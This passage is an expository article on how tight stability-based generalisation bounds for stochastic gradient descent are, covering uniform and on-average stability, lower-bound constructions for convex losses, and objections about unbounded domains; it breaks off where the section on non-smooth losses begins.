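# How tight are stability-based generalisation bounds for stochastic gradient descent?

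## The generalisation gap, stability and what a lower bound proves

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard algorithm for training machine-learning models. It repeatedly picks a training example and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error on that example, often millions of times. The trained model can do well on its training examples but badly on new data, and a generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the difference. Some of these bounds rely on algorithmic stability. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the model it produces, and such a model's performance on the training data is a fair guide to its performance on new data. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) applied this idea to SGD, and theorists have since tried to work out how close the resulting bounds are to the actual difference.

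### Risk, gap and excess risk

An unknown probability distribution D generates examples z. For an image classifier, z is a picture together with its correct label. The training sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n independent draws from D. A parameter vector w describes a model, and a loss function f(w; z) measures how badly model w does on example z. Two averages of the loss matter:

- the population risk R(w) = E f(w; z), the expected loss on a fresh example from D;
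- the empirical risk R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; zᵢ), the average loss on the n training examples.

Only the empirical risk can be computed, because D is unknown. The generalisation gap of the trained model is R(w) − R_S(w). Unless stated otherwise, "the gap" means the expectation of this difference over the random sample and any randomness in the algorithm. Many papers call the gap "generalisation error", and Hardt and colleagues subtract in the other order. Hardt and Recht (2021) note in their textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, that some writers call it "excess risk", which most theorists use for a different quantity.

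For a model chosen before looking at the data, the expected gap is zero, and sampling noise keeps the actual gap at around 1/√n. This argument no longer holds after training, because w then depends on S. Hardt and Recht describe an extreme case in which all the training labels in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, are replaced with random ones. A standard neural network still reaches zero training loss, but its test error is 90%, the same as random guessing.

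Excess risk compares the trained model with the best one available: it is R(w) − R(w*), where w* has the lowest population risk of any allowed model. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, use the standard way of splitting it:

R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w) − R_S(w)] + [R_S(w) − min R_S] + [min R_S − R(w*)].

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. The second is the optimisation error, the amount by which the algorithm's empirical risk exceeds the minimum. The third is at most zero in expectation, because the minimum of R_S cannot exceed R_S(w*) and, since w* does not depend on the sample, R_S(w*) equals R(w*) on average. So expected excess risk is at most the expected gap plus the expected optimisation error. Longer training usually shrinks the optimisation error but may widen the gap, which is why a bound on the gap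 that grows with training time is of practical interest.

### The algorithm and its variants

At step t, SGD selects an example z from the sample and sets

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜ ∇f(wₜ; z),

where ηₜ is the step size and ∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. After T steps it returns the last parameter vector or an average of several. If the allowed parameters form a bounded set, the algorithm projects back onto the set whenever a step leaves it. Where the loss has a kink and no gradient exists, any slope that stays below the graph (a subgradient) will do. The variants differ in how they select z:

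- One-pass SGD uses every example once, so T = n.
- Multi-pass SGD goes through the sample K times, so T = Kn, shuffling the order once at the start or again before each pass.
- With-replacement SGD picks an example uniformly at random at every step. After n steps, some 37% of the examples are typically still unused and others have come up several times.
- Full-batch gradient descent uses the average gradient over all n examples at every step and involves no randomness.

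In one-pass SGD, each step uses an example that had no influence on the current parameters, so the gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. For convex Lipschitz losses, a classical analysis going back to Nemirovsky and Yudin in 1983 uses this to bound the excess risk directly, without bounding the generalisation gap. The bound is of order 1/√n, the best possible rate. This argument no longer applies once an example is reused, and Hardt and colleagues used stability to cover the second and later passes.

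### Conditions on the loss

Nearly every theorem on the stability of SGD assumes some of the following four properties of f as a function of w.

- *L-Lipschitz*: |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all u and v, so the loss never changes faster than at rate L. The function |w| is 1-Lipschitz. The function w² is not Lipschitz on the whole line, because it keeps getting steeper, but on the interval from −1 to 1 it is Lipschitz with L = 2.
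- *β-smooth*: ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖, so the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The function βw²/2 qualifies. The function |w| does not, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero however small the move.
- *Convex*: f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩, so the graph lies on or above each of its tangents. Both |w| and w² are convex, and cos w is not.
- *γ-strongly convex*: the same inequality with an extra (γ/2)‖u − v‖² on the right, so the graph curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola. The function γw²/2 qualifies and |w| does not. Adding (γ/2)‖w‖², the penalty known as weight decay, makes any convex loss γ-strongly convex.

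Combinations of properties matter more than the individual properties. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩} for an input x with label y = ±1, is convex and, for bounded inputs, Lipschitz. But it has a kink, so theorems for smooth losses do not cover it. Neural network losses are generally not convex.

### Three ways to measure stability

*Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls two training sets S and S′ twin datasets if they are identical except for one example. A(S) denotes the parameters that algorithm A returns on S.

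*Uniform stability* is the largest value of E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] over all twin datasets S and S′ and all test points z. The expectation is over only the algorithm's random choices, such as the order of the examples, and the definition does not depend on the data distribution.

*Argument stability* is the distance ‖A(S) − A(S′)‖ between the two parameter vectors, again in expectation over the algorithm's random choices and usually in the worst case over twin datasets S and S′. For an L-Lipschitz loss, uniform stability is at most L times this distance. Almost every stability analysis of SGD bounds this distance, because it is easy to track from one step to the next.

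*On-average stability* depends on the data distribution D. Let S be a sample drawn from D, let z′ᵢ be one more example drawn from D, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′ᵢ. On-average stability is the expected value of f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ), averaged over the positions i. It measures how much training on an example improves the model's performance on that example, on average.

The study of algorithmic stability predates its use for SGD. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis with formalising the idea in 1974. Most accounts begin with Rogers and Wagner in 1978 and Devroye and Wagner in 1979, who studied nearest-neighbour rules, which label a point by a vote among the closest training points. These rules can produce so many different classifiers that bounds based on the size of the model class are useless, yet each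 training point affects only its own neighbourhood. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced uniform stability and proved that support vector machines and regularised regression have it. Its definition removes an example instead of replacing it, and stability ε under removal implies at most 2ε under replacement. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) showed that, in a very general setting, a problem is learnable exactly when some stable rule comes close to minimising the empirical risk. Work on uniform stability before 2016 mostly concerned exact minimisers, whereas Hardt and colleagues analysed the path of an algorithm that stops after T steps. Since then, as *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) recounts, research has moved from worst-case measures towards ones that depend on the data.

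### Why the gap equals an average swap

On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap. The proof takes a few lines and requires only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution.

Start with the empirical risk. Its expectation is the average over i of E f(A(S); zᵢ), the loss on an example that was part of the training set. Now swap zᵢ for the fresh example z′ᵢ, both in the training set and as the test point. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ come from the same distribution, the swap changes nothing on average:

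E f(A(S); zᵢ) = E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ).

The population risk is simpler still. The example z′ᵢ is not in S, so it serves as a fresh test point for A(S), and E R(A(S)) = E f(A(S); z′ᵢ). Subtract one from the other and average over i:

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[f(A(S); z′ᵢ) − f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ)].

The left side is the expected gap and the right side is on-average stability. Versions of this identity appear in Bousquet and Elisseeff, in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, and in Hardt and Recht's textbook. If the order of the examples does not affect the algorithm, a single position i is enough. One-pass SGD in a fixed order needs the average over positions, because the first example influences all later steps, while the last influences only one.

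The identity is exact and does not depend on convexity, smoothness or the number of parameters. The bound can become loose only when we replace the average on the right with the uniform stability, which is at least as large as each term and therefore bounds the expected gap. The identity averages over datasets drawn from D, evaluates only the swapped-in example, and lets positive and negative changes cancel. Uniform stability instead takes the worst case over all datasets, however improbable under D, and all test points, but we can bound it without knowing D.

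### Three questions of tightness

A simple example shows where stability bounds can be loose. Suppose the examples are numbers between −1 and 1, the model is a single number w in the same interval, and the loss is f(w; z) = (w − z)²/2. One-pass SGD with step size ηₜ = 1/t then returns exactly the average of the sample, which also minimises the empirical risk. The loss is 1-strongly convex and, on this interval, 2-Lipschitz. Hardt and Recht show that when the loss is γ-strongly convex and L-Lipschitz, the empirical risk minimiser has uniform stability at most 4L²/(γn), which is 16/n here.

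The true uniform stability is 4/n − 2/n². A sample of all ones reaches it when one of them becomes −1 and the test point is −1. The expected gap is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the data, and the expected excess risk is σ²/(2n). For n = 100 and two distributions, a fair coin with values ±1 and a fair coin with values ±0.1, the numbers are these:

| Quantity | Formula | Values ±1 | Values ±0.1 |
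|---|---|---|---|
| General bound on stability | 16/n | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uniform stability | 4/n − 2/n² | 0.0398 | 0.0398 |
| Expected gap | σ²/n | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Expected excess risk | σ²/(2n) | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Each step down the table is a separate question, and a bound can be tight at one step and hopeless at another.

**Does the bound match the stability?** The general theorem's bound is four times too large here because its proof covers every strongly convex loss. The proofs for SGD add up the worst-case growth in distance at each step, which leaves open whether a single loss can produce the worst case at every step. Showing that one can requires a loss function and a pair of twin datasets, but no data distribution. Zhang and colleagues found such examples for smooth convex losses, with stability that matches the Hardt, Recht and Singer bound up to a constant factor.

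With values of ±0.1, the uniform stability is about 400 times the generalisation gap, because the dataset that attains it never occurs. Closing this distance takes a distribution whose typical samples are nearly as bad as the worst pair of datasets differing in one example. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves that, for models with more parameters than the data can pin down, if an algorithm learns well enough, no bound that ignores the distribution is tight on its gap for every distribution. In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have tight bounds, while certain built-in preferences make an algorithm unstable and rule out tight bounds.

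The generalisation gap does not determine the excess risk. In the table they differ by a factor of two because the optimisation error is zero, but in general either can be zero while the other is as large as the problem allows. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is perfectly stable and has no gap, but its excess risk can be that large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example with a large gap and no excess risk. The examples are numbers between 0 and 1, a model is a finite set of such numbers, and the loss is 1 if the example lies in the set and 0 otherwise. The learning rule returns the empty set if the sample contains a repeated value, and otherwise returns the sample itself. On any continuous distribution there are no repeats, so the rule gets every training example wrong and every new example right. The empirical risk is 1 and the population risk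 is 0, so the gap is −1 and the excess risk is zero. On other distributions the excess risk still goes to zero as n grows, so the rule eventually learns on every distribution, even though it is never stable on continuous ones.

One-pass SGD can behave much like this contrived-looking example. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2023) constructs convex problems on which it attains the optimal excess risk while its training error and generalisation gap both stay above a constant. This requires a large optimisation error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, on a learnable problem, a rule that nearly minimises the empirical risk has a vanishing gap on a given distribution exactly when its excess risk vanishes there.

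### How to read a lower bound

Upper bounds in this field hold for every problem in a class, for example all convex, β-smooth, L-Lipschitz losses on any data. A lower bound proves that at least one problem in the class is as bad as the bound states. When the two agree, the upper bound is tight for the class, and nobody can improve it without adding an assumption. It may still be far too large for a particular model and dataset, as the ±0.1 column of the table illustrates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the stability of SGD on smooth convex losses can worsen in proportion to training time, but they remark that generalisation does not commonly deteriorate that way in practice. Their lower bounds concern worst-case twins, and they leave matching lower bounds for the average version open.

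It also matters what the bad example may depend on. In one from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, the dimension d depends on the number of training points n. Each data point is a list of d random bits, and the loss of a parameter vector w is its length after deleting the coordinates where the bit is 0. The best model is w = 0, which has zero loss. If d = 2ⁿ, then with probability above 63% some coordinate has bit 0 in all n training points. The unit vector along that coordinate minimises the empirical risk, which is zero, but its population risk is 1/2.

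As stated, the example changes with n. With 1,024 coordinates, the trap is likely at n = 10, but its probability is below one in a million at n = 30, so collecting more data for that problem would soon make the trap very unlikely. The same paper then uses infinitely many coordinates to construct a single problem that is bad at every sample size. This is a much stronger result than showing that each sample size has its own bad problem.

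The weaker statement, in which the hard problem may change with n, is enough to show that a worst-case upper bound is tight, because the upper bound covers all problems at each n. Error on every fixed problem may still fall faster than the bound. Bousquet and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, explain this with learning curves, the plots of error against sample size. A guarantee that covers all distributions at once describes only the upper envelope of these curves. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) likewise notes that worst-case lower bounds may use a new distribution at each n. The envelope can lie far above the curve for any fixed problem. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) contains a class of problems where the best worst-case excess risk is 1/4 at every sample size, which an algorithm achieves by always answering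 1/2. A different algorithm learns each fixed problem in the class at a nearly exponential rate.

Lower bounds for SGD also depend on the dimension and the step size. Koren and colleagues need at least 2^(4n log n) dimensions, which at n = 30 already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is reasonable to doubt that their construction bears on real models. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) reduces the requirement to a constant times n log n, and large models commonly have more parameters than that. This makes the objection much weaker, although the loss is still constructed specifically to prove the bound.

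In that theorem the bad distribution may depend on n and the step size η. This is the right setup for judging a step size fixed in advance, such as η = 1/√n, because the data may then come from any distribution. But a user who tries several step sizes on one dataset and keeps the best may avoid the bad case, since a distribution that is bad for one η may be harmless for another. To rule this out, a theorem would need a single distribution that is bad for every η. Similarly, if the bad distribution may depend on the number of steps T, the theorem leaves open whether the same distribution would still be bad with fewer or more steps.

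## Smooth convex losses: the bound that grows with training time, and examples that reach it

Hardt and colleagues proved their main bound for losses that are convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps T, which suggests that longer training makes a model generalise worse. SGD's stability can worsen at exactly this rate, and its generalisation gap can grow at half this rate. The evidence for such growth in excess risk is weaker, because the examples that show it let the parameters move far from their starting point.

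### How one example pushes two runs apart

Twin datasets S and S′ differ only in position i. SGD runs on both from the same starting point and draws the same position from each at every step. After t steps, the two parameter vectors are wₜ and w′ₜ, and the distance between them is δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖, so δ₀ = 0. Hardt and colleagues bound δₜ₊₁ in terms of δₜ, in an inequality they call the growth recursion.

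Suppose the runs draw a position other than i. Both then take a gradient step on the same loss, one from a point u and the other from a point v. The squared distance after the step is

‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨∇f(u) − ∇f(v), u − v⟩ + η²‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖².

For a convex β-smooth function, the inner product in the middle is at least (1/β)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖², a property that textbooks call co-coercivity. The squared distance after the step is therefore at most

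‖u − v‖² − η(2/β − η)‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖²,

which is no larger than ‖u − v‖² as long as η ≤ 2/β. So a step on a shared example never pushes the runs apart. The threshold is exact. On the parabola βw²/2 a gradient step multiplies w by 1 − ηβ, so it multiplies the distance between two runs by |1 − ηβ|, and this exceeds 1 as soon as η exceeds 2/β.

If the runs draw position i, they step on different losses. Each gradient has length at most L, so each run moves by at most ηL, and the distance grows by at most 2ηL. With-replacement SGD draws position i with probability 1/n, which gives

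E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

After T steps the expected distance is at most 2LηT/n. Since the loss is L-Lipschitz, the loss on any test point differs by at most L times that, and so

uniform stability ≤ 2L²ηT/n.

When the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. Projecting onto a bounded convex set cannot increase the distance between two points, so the bound also holds for projected SGD. For shuffled passes with a constant step size, the argument is even shorter. In K passes each run uses position i exactly K times, so the distance cannot exceed 2ηLK, which equals 2LηT/n because T = nK, whatever the order. Hardt and colleagues also show that returning the average of the parameter vectors, instead of the last one, halves the bound, because a change made at step t affects only the later vectors in the average.

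The bound depends on the step size η and the number of steps T only through their product ηT. Ten thousand steps of size 0.01 and a thousand steps of size 0.1 give the same bound, provided both step sizes are under 2/β.

The bound can be loose for three reasons. The recursion ignores that a step on a shared example may bring the two runs closer together, because of curvature. When the runs use different examples, their gradients may be small or point in similar directions, so the distance grows by less than 2ηL. The loss on the test point may also have a slope less than L along the line between the two runs' parameters. The bound is exact only if none of this happens at any step, and it is not obvious that any single loss function avoids all three.

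### Strong convexity puts a ceiling on the growth

If the loss is γ-strongly convex, curvature pulls the two runs together at every step. For η ≤ 1/β, a step on a shared example multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηγ. When the runs use different examples, the distance first shrinks by the same factor and then grows by at most 2ηL. The recursion becomes

E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηγ) E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

The increase of 2ηL/n at each step is constant, while the contraction ηγ E δₜ grows with the distance. The two are equal at a distance of 2L/(γn), which the expected distance never exceeds. Multiplying by L gives a uniform stability of at most 2L²/(γn), which does not depend on T.

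With L = 1, n = 1000, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the ceiling under strong convexity is 0.02. The bound for merely convex losses reaches 0.02 after 1,000 steps, or one pass, and 0.2 after ten passes. Strong convexity therefore improves the guarantee only after the first pass, and by a factor of ten after ten passes.

A strongly convex function such as w² cannot be Lipschitz on the whole space, so the theorem requires SGD to project onto a bounded set. L is then the length of the longest gradient on that set. If the strong convexity comes from a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖², and the loss is never negative and equals 1 at w = 0, then the penalised minimiser lies within √(2/γ) of the origin. SGD can therefore project onto the ball of that radius without excluding the minimiser.

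The penalty moves the minimiser away from that of the original loss. A common compromise is to set γ to about 1/√n. The stability bound with weight decay is then 2L²/√n, the same as the convex bound for a run without a penalty that stops early, at ηT = √n.

### What the bound implies for several passes

To bound the excess risk, Hardt and colleagues add the optimisation error to the stability. For the averaged parameters, a classical result bounds the optimisation error by D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2, where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser of the empirical risk. The stability of the average adds L²ηT/n. With the best choice of η, the total is

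(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T).

After a single pass (T = n), this bound is √3 · DL/√n, and it falls towards √2 · DL/√n as T grows. The classical analysis of one-pass SGD gives DL/√n. So the stability guarantee for many passes is worse than the classical one for a single pass, by a factor of at most 1.73.

This depends on shrinking the step size η as T grows. The best η keeps ηT between 0.58 and 0.71 times D√n/L however many passes SGD makes. If η stays fixed, the bound grows in proportion to T.

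### A linear loss that meets the bound exactly

Let each example z be a random unit vector with mean zero, for instance a uniformly random direction, and let the loss be f(w; z) = −⟨z, w⟩. It is 1-Lipschitz and convex, and its gradient −z does not depend on w, so it is β-smooth for every β, however small. Training starts from w = 0. Each step adds η times the drawn example, and after T steps

w_T = η(z₍₁₎ + … + z₍T₎),

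where z₍ₜ₎ is the example that SGD drew at step t.

Suppose the datasets S and S′ differ in one example, which is v in S and −v in S′. If SGD draws this example N times, the two runs end up 2ηN apart along v, and the run on S has a loss exactly 2ηN larger on the test point −v. With replacement, N is T/n on average, so the uniform stability is exactly 2ηT/n, which equals the upper bound with L = 1. Every inequality in the proof holds with equality here because a linear loss has no curvature, the two gradients are opposite and have the maximum length, and the test loss is as steep as possible along the line between the runs. Improving the constant 2 in the theorem therefore requires another assumption.

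The population risk R(w) = −⟨E z, w⟩ is 0 at every w because z has mean zero. The empirical risk is −⟨z̄, w⟩, where z̄ is the sample average. The expected value of w_T over the random draws is ηT z̄, so the expected empirical risk at w_T is −ηT E‖z̄‖². For n independent unit vectors with mean zero, E‖z̄‖² = 1/n, so the expected gap is ηT/n, half the stability bound.

With n = 1000, η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, SGD uses each example ten times on average. The bound is 0.2 and the true gap is 0.1. The bound is twice as large because it allows for the worst case, where the replacement example points in the opposite direction to the original. Two random examples in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles.

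This bound on the gap is as tight as one could reasonably hope for, but the gap does no harm here. Every w has population risk zero, so the excess risk is zero however long SGD runs. SGD lowers the training loss to about −0.1 by fitting accidental imbalances in the sample, which does not change the expected loss on new data. A lower bound on the gap, even an exact one, therefore does not prove that longer training makes the model worse. Proving that requires a loss for which fitting the imbalances increases the population risk.

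### Quadratic losses with one flat direction

A linear loss has no minimum, so one might suspect that the growth depends on this peculiarity. Zhang and colleagues obtained the same growth from quadratic losses of the form

f(w; z) = ½ wᵀAw − y⟨x, w⟩,

where an example z consists of an input x and a number y, and the matrix A sets the curvature. They pick a unit vector v along which A has no curvature at all. The twin datasets contain (v, ½) and (−v, ½) in the position where they differ, and all the other inputs are at right angles to v. Steps on the other examples then leave the difference between the runs untouched, and each draw of the differing example adds η to it. The expected distance after T steps is exactly ηT/n.

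The upper bound requires a Lipschitz loss, but quadratics are not Lipschitz on the whole space. Zhang and colleagues show by induction that SGD stays within a certain region around the origin. They keep the loss quadratic inside that region and make it grow linearly outside, as in the Huber loss. This makes the loss Lipschitz everywhere without changing SGD's path.

Their theorem for convex losses gives a lower bound of LηT/(2n) on stability. This bound has L where the upper bound has L² because the construction fixes the length of the inputs at one. For L near 1, the two bounds differ by a factor of about four. The linear loss gives a sharper constant, but the quadratics show that SGD becomes unstable even when the loss curves in every direction except one.

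Giving the direction v some curvature λ changes the recursion to

E δₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) E δₜ + η/n.

Because this is an equality, it shows exactly how curvature affects the distance. The distance grows linearly when λ = 0 and levels off at 1/(γn) when λ = γ > 0. From this, Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound of 1/(16γn) on the stability for γ-strongly convex losses with η = 1/(2β). This matches the upper bound 2L²/(γn) in its dependence on γ and n, but the constants are far apart. The proof also sets γ to half of β, so the loss curves almost equally in all directions. When λ is negative, the distance grows faster than linearly, which is the starting point for non-convex losses.

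The paper describes the right angle between the swapped example and all the others as a corner case. Real examples overlap, and if other examples had a component along v and their losses curved in that direction, steps on them would pull the two runs back together.

### The same gap for every order of the examples

The quadratics determine only the worst-case stability. In *Select without Fear*, Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023) proved a lower bound on the generalisation gap itself for gradient descent with any batch schedule that does not depend on the data. This includes SGD with and without replacement, passes in a fixed order, mini-batches of any size and full-batch gradient descent.

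For convex, L-Lipschitz, β-smooth losses and η ≤ 2/β, they prove that the largest gap over all problems in the class lies between

L²ηT/(2n) and 2L²ηT/n

for every schedule in the family. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four. For γ-strongly convex losses and a suitable constant step size, the largest gap lies between L²/(32γn) and 4L²/(γn), where L now limits the gradients along the path of training. That is a factor of 128, but both bounds have the same dependence on γ and n.

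For the linear loss, the schedule makes no difference because the average of any batch has an expected inner product of exactly 1/n with the sample average z̄. Each step therefore lowers the expected training loss by η/n and leaves the population risk at zero. After T steps the gap is ηT/n for any batch size. If the loss is scaled to be L-Lipschitz, the gap is L²ηT/n, which narrows the factor of four to two.

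Nikolakakis and colleagues conclude that random batches have no advantage over deterministic ones for the generalisation gap, and that the schedule mainly affects how fast the training loss falls. Two schedules may still produce different gaps on a particular dataset.

They also found a case where uniform stability is the wrong measure. Suppose an algorithm goes through n examples in a fixed order, with steps that shrink during each pass and return to the initial size η₁ at the start of the next. The loss is ⟨z, w⟩, where z has d entries, each +1 or −1. The worst case is two datasets that differ only in the first example, which always gets the largest step. After K passes, the uniform stability is 2Kdη₁, which does not improve with more data. Averaging over the position of the differing example gives a bound of 2d/n times the sum of all the step sizes.

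For example, if the steps shrink as η₁/t, with n = 1000 and a single pass, the uniform stability is about 130 times larger than the averaged bound. This gap comes entirely from the shrinking steps, since with a constant step size the first example has no more influence than any other and the two numbers are equal. Visiting the examples in random order also removes much of the gap, because the differing example is then equally likely to be used at any step.

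### Overfitting that raises the population risk

The linear loss leaves the excess risk at zero. To make the gap harmful, one can add a slight curvature, so that the population risk has a unique minimum and moving away from it costs something. Zhang, Teng and Zhang (2023), in *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization*, do this in one dimension. They use the loss

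f(w; z) = w²/(2ηT) + zw,

where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability and ηT ≥ 1. The curvature 1/(ηT) is at most 1, so the loss is 1-smooth. On average the term zw vanishes, which leaves the population risk R(w) = w²/(2ηT). The best model is w = 0, and training starts there. Any movement is therefore overfitting.

The empirical risk is w²/(2ηT) + z̄w, with its minimum at −ηT z̄. The average z̄ of n fair coin flips typically has a size of about 1/√n, so the minimum lies some ηT/√n away from the best model. Full-batch gradient descent follows

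wₜ₊₁ = (1 − 1/T)wₜ − ηz̄.

The algorithm starts at zero and covers about 63% of the distance to the empirical minimum in T steps. The expected population risk is then close to 0.2 ηT/n. If it returns the average of its parameters, as in the paper, the average covers about 37% of the distance and the risk is close to 0.07 ηT/n.

With-replacement SGD follows the same path as gradient descent in expectation. Because R is convex, SGD's expected risk is at least the risk at its expected position, so choosing examples at random cannot remove the overfitting. For n = 1000 and ηT = 100, gradient descent typically ends near w = 2 or w = −2, and the population risk rises from zero to about 0.02.

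The theorems also contain a term 1/(ηT) for too little training, which comes from a different loss with no randomness. It is a bowl in two dimensions, steep in one and with curvature 1/(ηT) in the other. Training starts one unit from the minimum in each. The shallow coordinate shrinks by a factor of only about 1 − 1/T per step, so after T steps more than a third of it is typically left. Zhang, Teng and Zhang show that the excess risk is at least 1/(288ηT). Together, the two examples give a worst-case excess risk of order

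1/(ηT) + ηT/n

for both full-batch gradient descent and SGD, when no single model fits all the data perfectly. (When one does, the rates can be faster.)

This matches the upper bound from Hardt and colleagues' analysis. That analysis has an additional term ηL²/2 from the noise in single-example gradients, but the stability term outweighs it once T exceeds n/2. The sum is smallest at ηT = √n, where it is of order 1/√n. Shorter training leaves a large optimisation error, and longer training makes the model worse in the worst case. Ignoring constants, the best ηT for n = 1000 is around 32, so the run with ηT = 100 has a value about three times too large.

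The loss depends on η and T, so the bad example is different for each amount of training. The loss designed for T₀ steps is strongly convex with γ = 1/(ηT₀). If training continues well past T₀ steps, the parameters therefore settle at the empirical minimum, and the expected population risk levels off at ηT₀/(2n).

### Do the examples need an unbounded domain?

In both the linear example and the one-dimensional parabola, nothing limits how far w can travel. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni object in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that the lower bounds of Zhang, Teng and Zhang and of Nikolakakis and colleagues allow unbounded losses. Learning is then impossible in general. Even estimating the loss of one fixed model can require arbitrarily many samples, because a rare example may have an enormous loss.

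Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, object that overfitting in the one-dimensional example becomes serious only when |w| reaches order √n. They conclude that the example shows an ill-posed problem rather than a real weakness of gradient descent.

Projecting w onto the interval from −1 to 1 keeps the parabola's population risk, w²/(2ηT), at or below 1/(2ηT), which is 0.005 at ηT = 100 and falls as training continues. Without projection, |w| passes 1 at about ηT = √n, which is also where the total 1/(ηT) + ηT/n is smallest. All the harm from training beyond the best stopping time therefore occurs outside the interval.

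The gap of the linear example shrinks in the same way. On the unit ball, the empirical risk −⟨z̄, w⟩ cannot go below −‖z̄‖, so no algorithm can have an expected gap above 1/√n. For n = 1000 and η = 0.01:

| Steps T | Stability bound 2ηT/n | Gap without projection | Highest possible gap on the unit ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.032 |

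The loss ranges from −1 to 1 on the ball, so the bound in the last row is vacuous, while the gap is still at most 0.032.

The objection concerns only what stability implies for the generalisation gap and the excess risk. The stability bound of Hardt and colleagues is still exact on a bounded domain. Let the examples be vectors of length at most one, and take twin datasets that consist of zeros apart from one example, which is v in S and −v in S′, where v has length one. After K shuffled passes the two runs are at ηKv and −ηKv. As long as ηK ≤ 1, both stay inside the unit ball, so projection changes nothing and their distance is 2ηK = 2ηT/n, which equals the upper bound. With η = 0.01, the distance matches the bound for a hundred passes, by which point the bound is vacuous.

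The theorem of Hardt and colleagues does not assume a bounded domain, and people who train models rarely project onto one, so the unbounded examples are a legitimate test of the theorem. But they are weak evidence about learning problems that are solvable.

A convincing example on a bounded set would have to use many dimensions. Burla and Livni cite a worst-case excess risk of order d/n + 1/√n for exact minimisers of the empirical risk, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the dimension and n is the number of examples. With one dimension and a thousand examples, exact minimisers can therefore overfit only a little. When d is comparable to n, the first term does not shrink as n grows, and exact minimisers can have a large excess risk.

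Burla and Livni prove, using 6n dimensions, that full-batch gradient descent with projection onto the unit ball can have generalisation error of order √(ηT/n^1.5) on convex Lipschitz losses once ηT exceeds √n. Ignoring constants, this lower bound equals the upper bound's ηT/n term at ηT = √n and then grows more slowly. At n = 1000 and ηT = 100, the lower bound is about 0.06 and the upper bound's term is 0.1. At ηT = n = 1000, the upper bound is of order 1 and no longer useful, while the lower bound is about 0.18. The lower bound reaches order 1 at ηT = n^1.5. Burla and Livni leave open where the true rate falls between the two bounds.

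Their theorem does not require the loss to be smooth, and its upper bound has an extra term η√T for non-smooth losses, so it does not settle the smooth case. On a bounded set, the bound of Hardt and colleagues limits the gap to order 1/√n for ηT up to √n, and the linear example reaches that order. For longer training, the upper bound keeps growing in proportion to ηT while the linear example stays at 1/√n. In 2025, Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni listed the population risk of multi-pass SGD on smooth losses over a bounded set as an open problem, and expected it to need quite different techniques from the non-smooth case.

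## Non-smooth convex losses: why SGD becomes less stable

Hardt and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that a step on a shared example never increases the distance between the two runs. This requires η ≤ 2/β, but a loss with a kink has no finite β, so no positive step size meets this condition.

Suppose the loss is the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩} and the input x has length one. The two runs differ only along x and lie on either side of the kink, with y⟨w, x⟩ = 0.999 in the first run and 1.001 in the second. If both runs now draw this same example, the second has zero loss and does not move. The first has a gradient of length one, so a step with η = 0.01 raises its y⟨w, x⟩ to 1.009. The distance between the runs grows from 0.002 to 0.008. When the loss has kinks, every step after the first draw of the differing example can add to the distance.

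### A recurrence from monotone subgradients

Bassily and colleagues limited this growth with the monotonicity of subgradients, a weaker property that holds for every convex function. If g_u and g_v are subgradients of the same convex function at u and v, adding the subgradient inequalities at the two points gives ⟨g_u − g_v, u − v⟩ ≥ 0.

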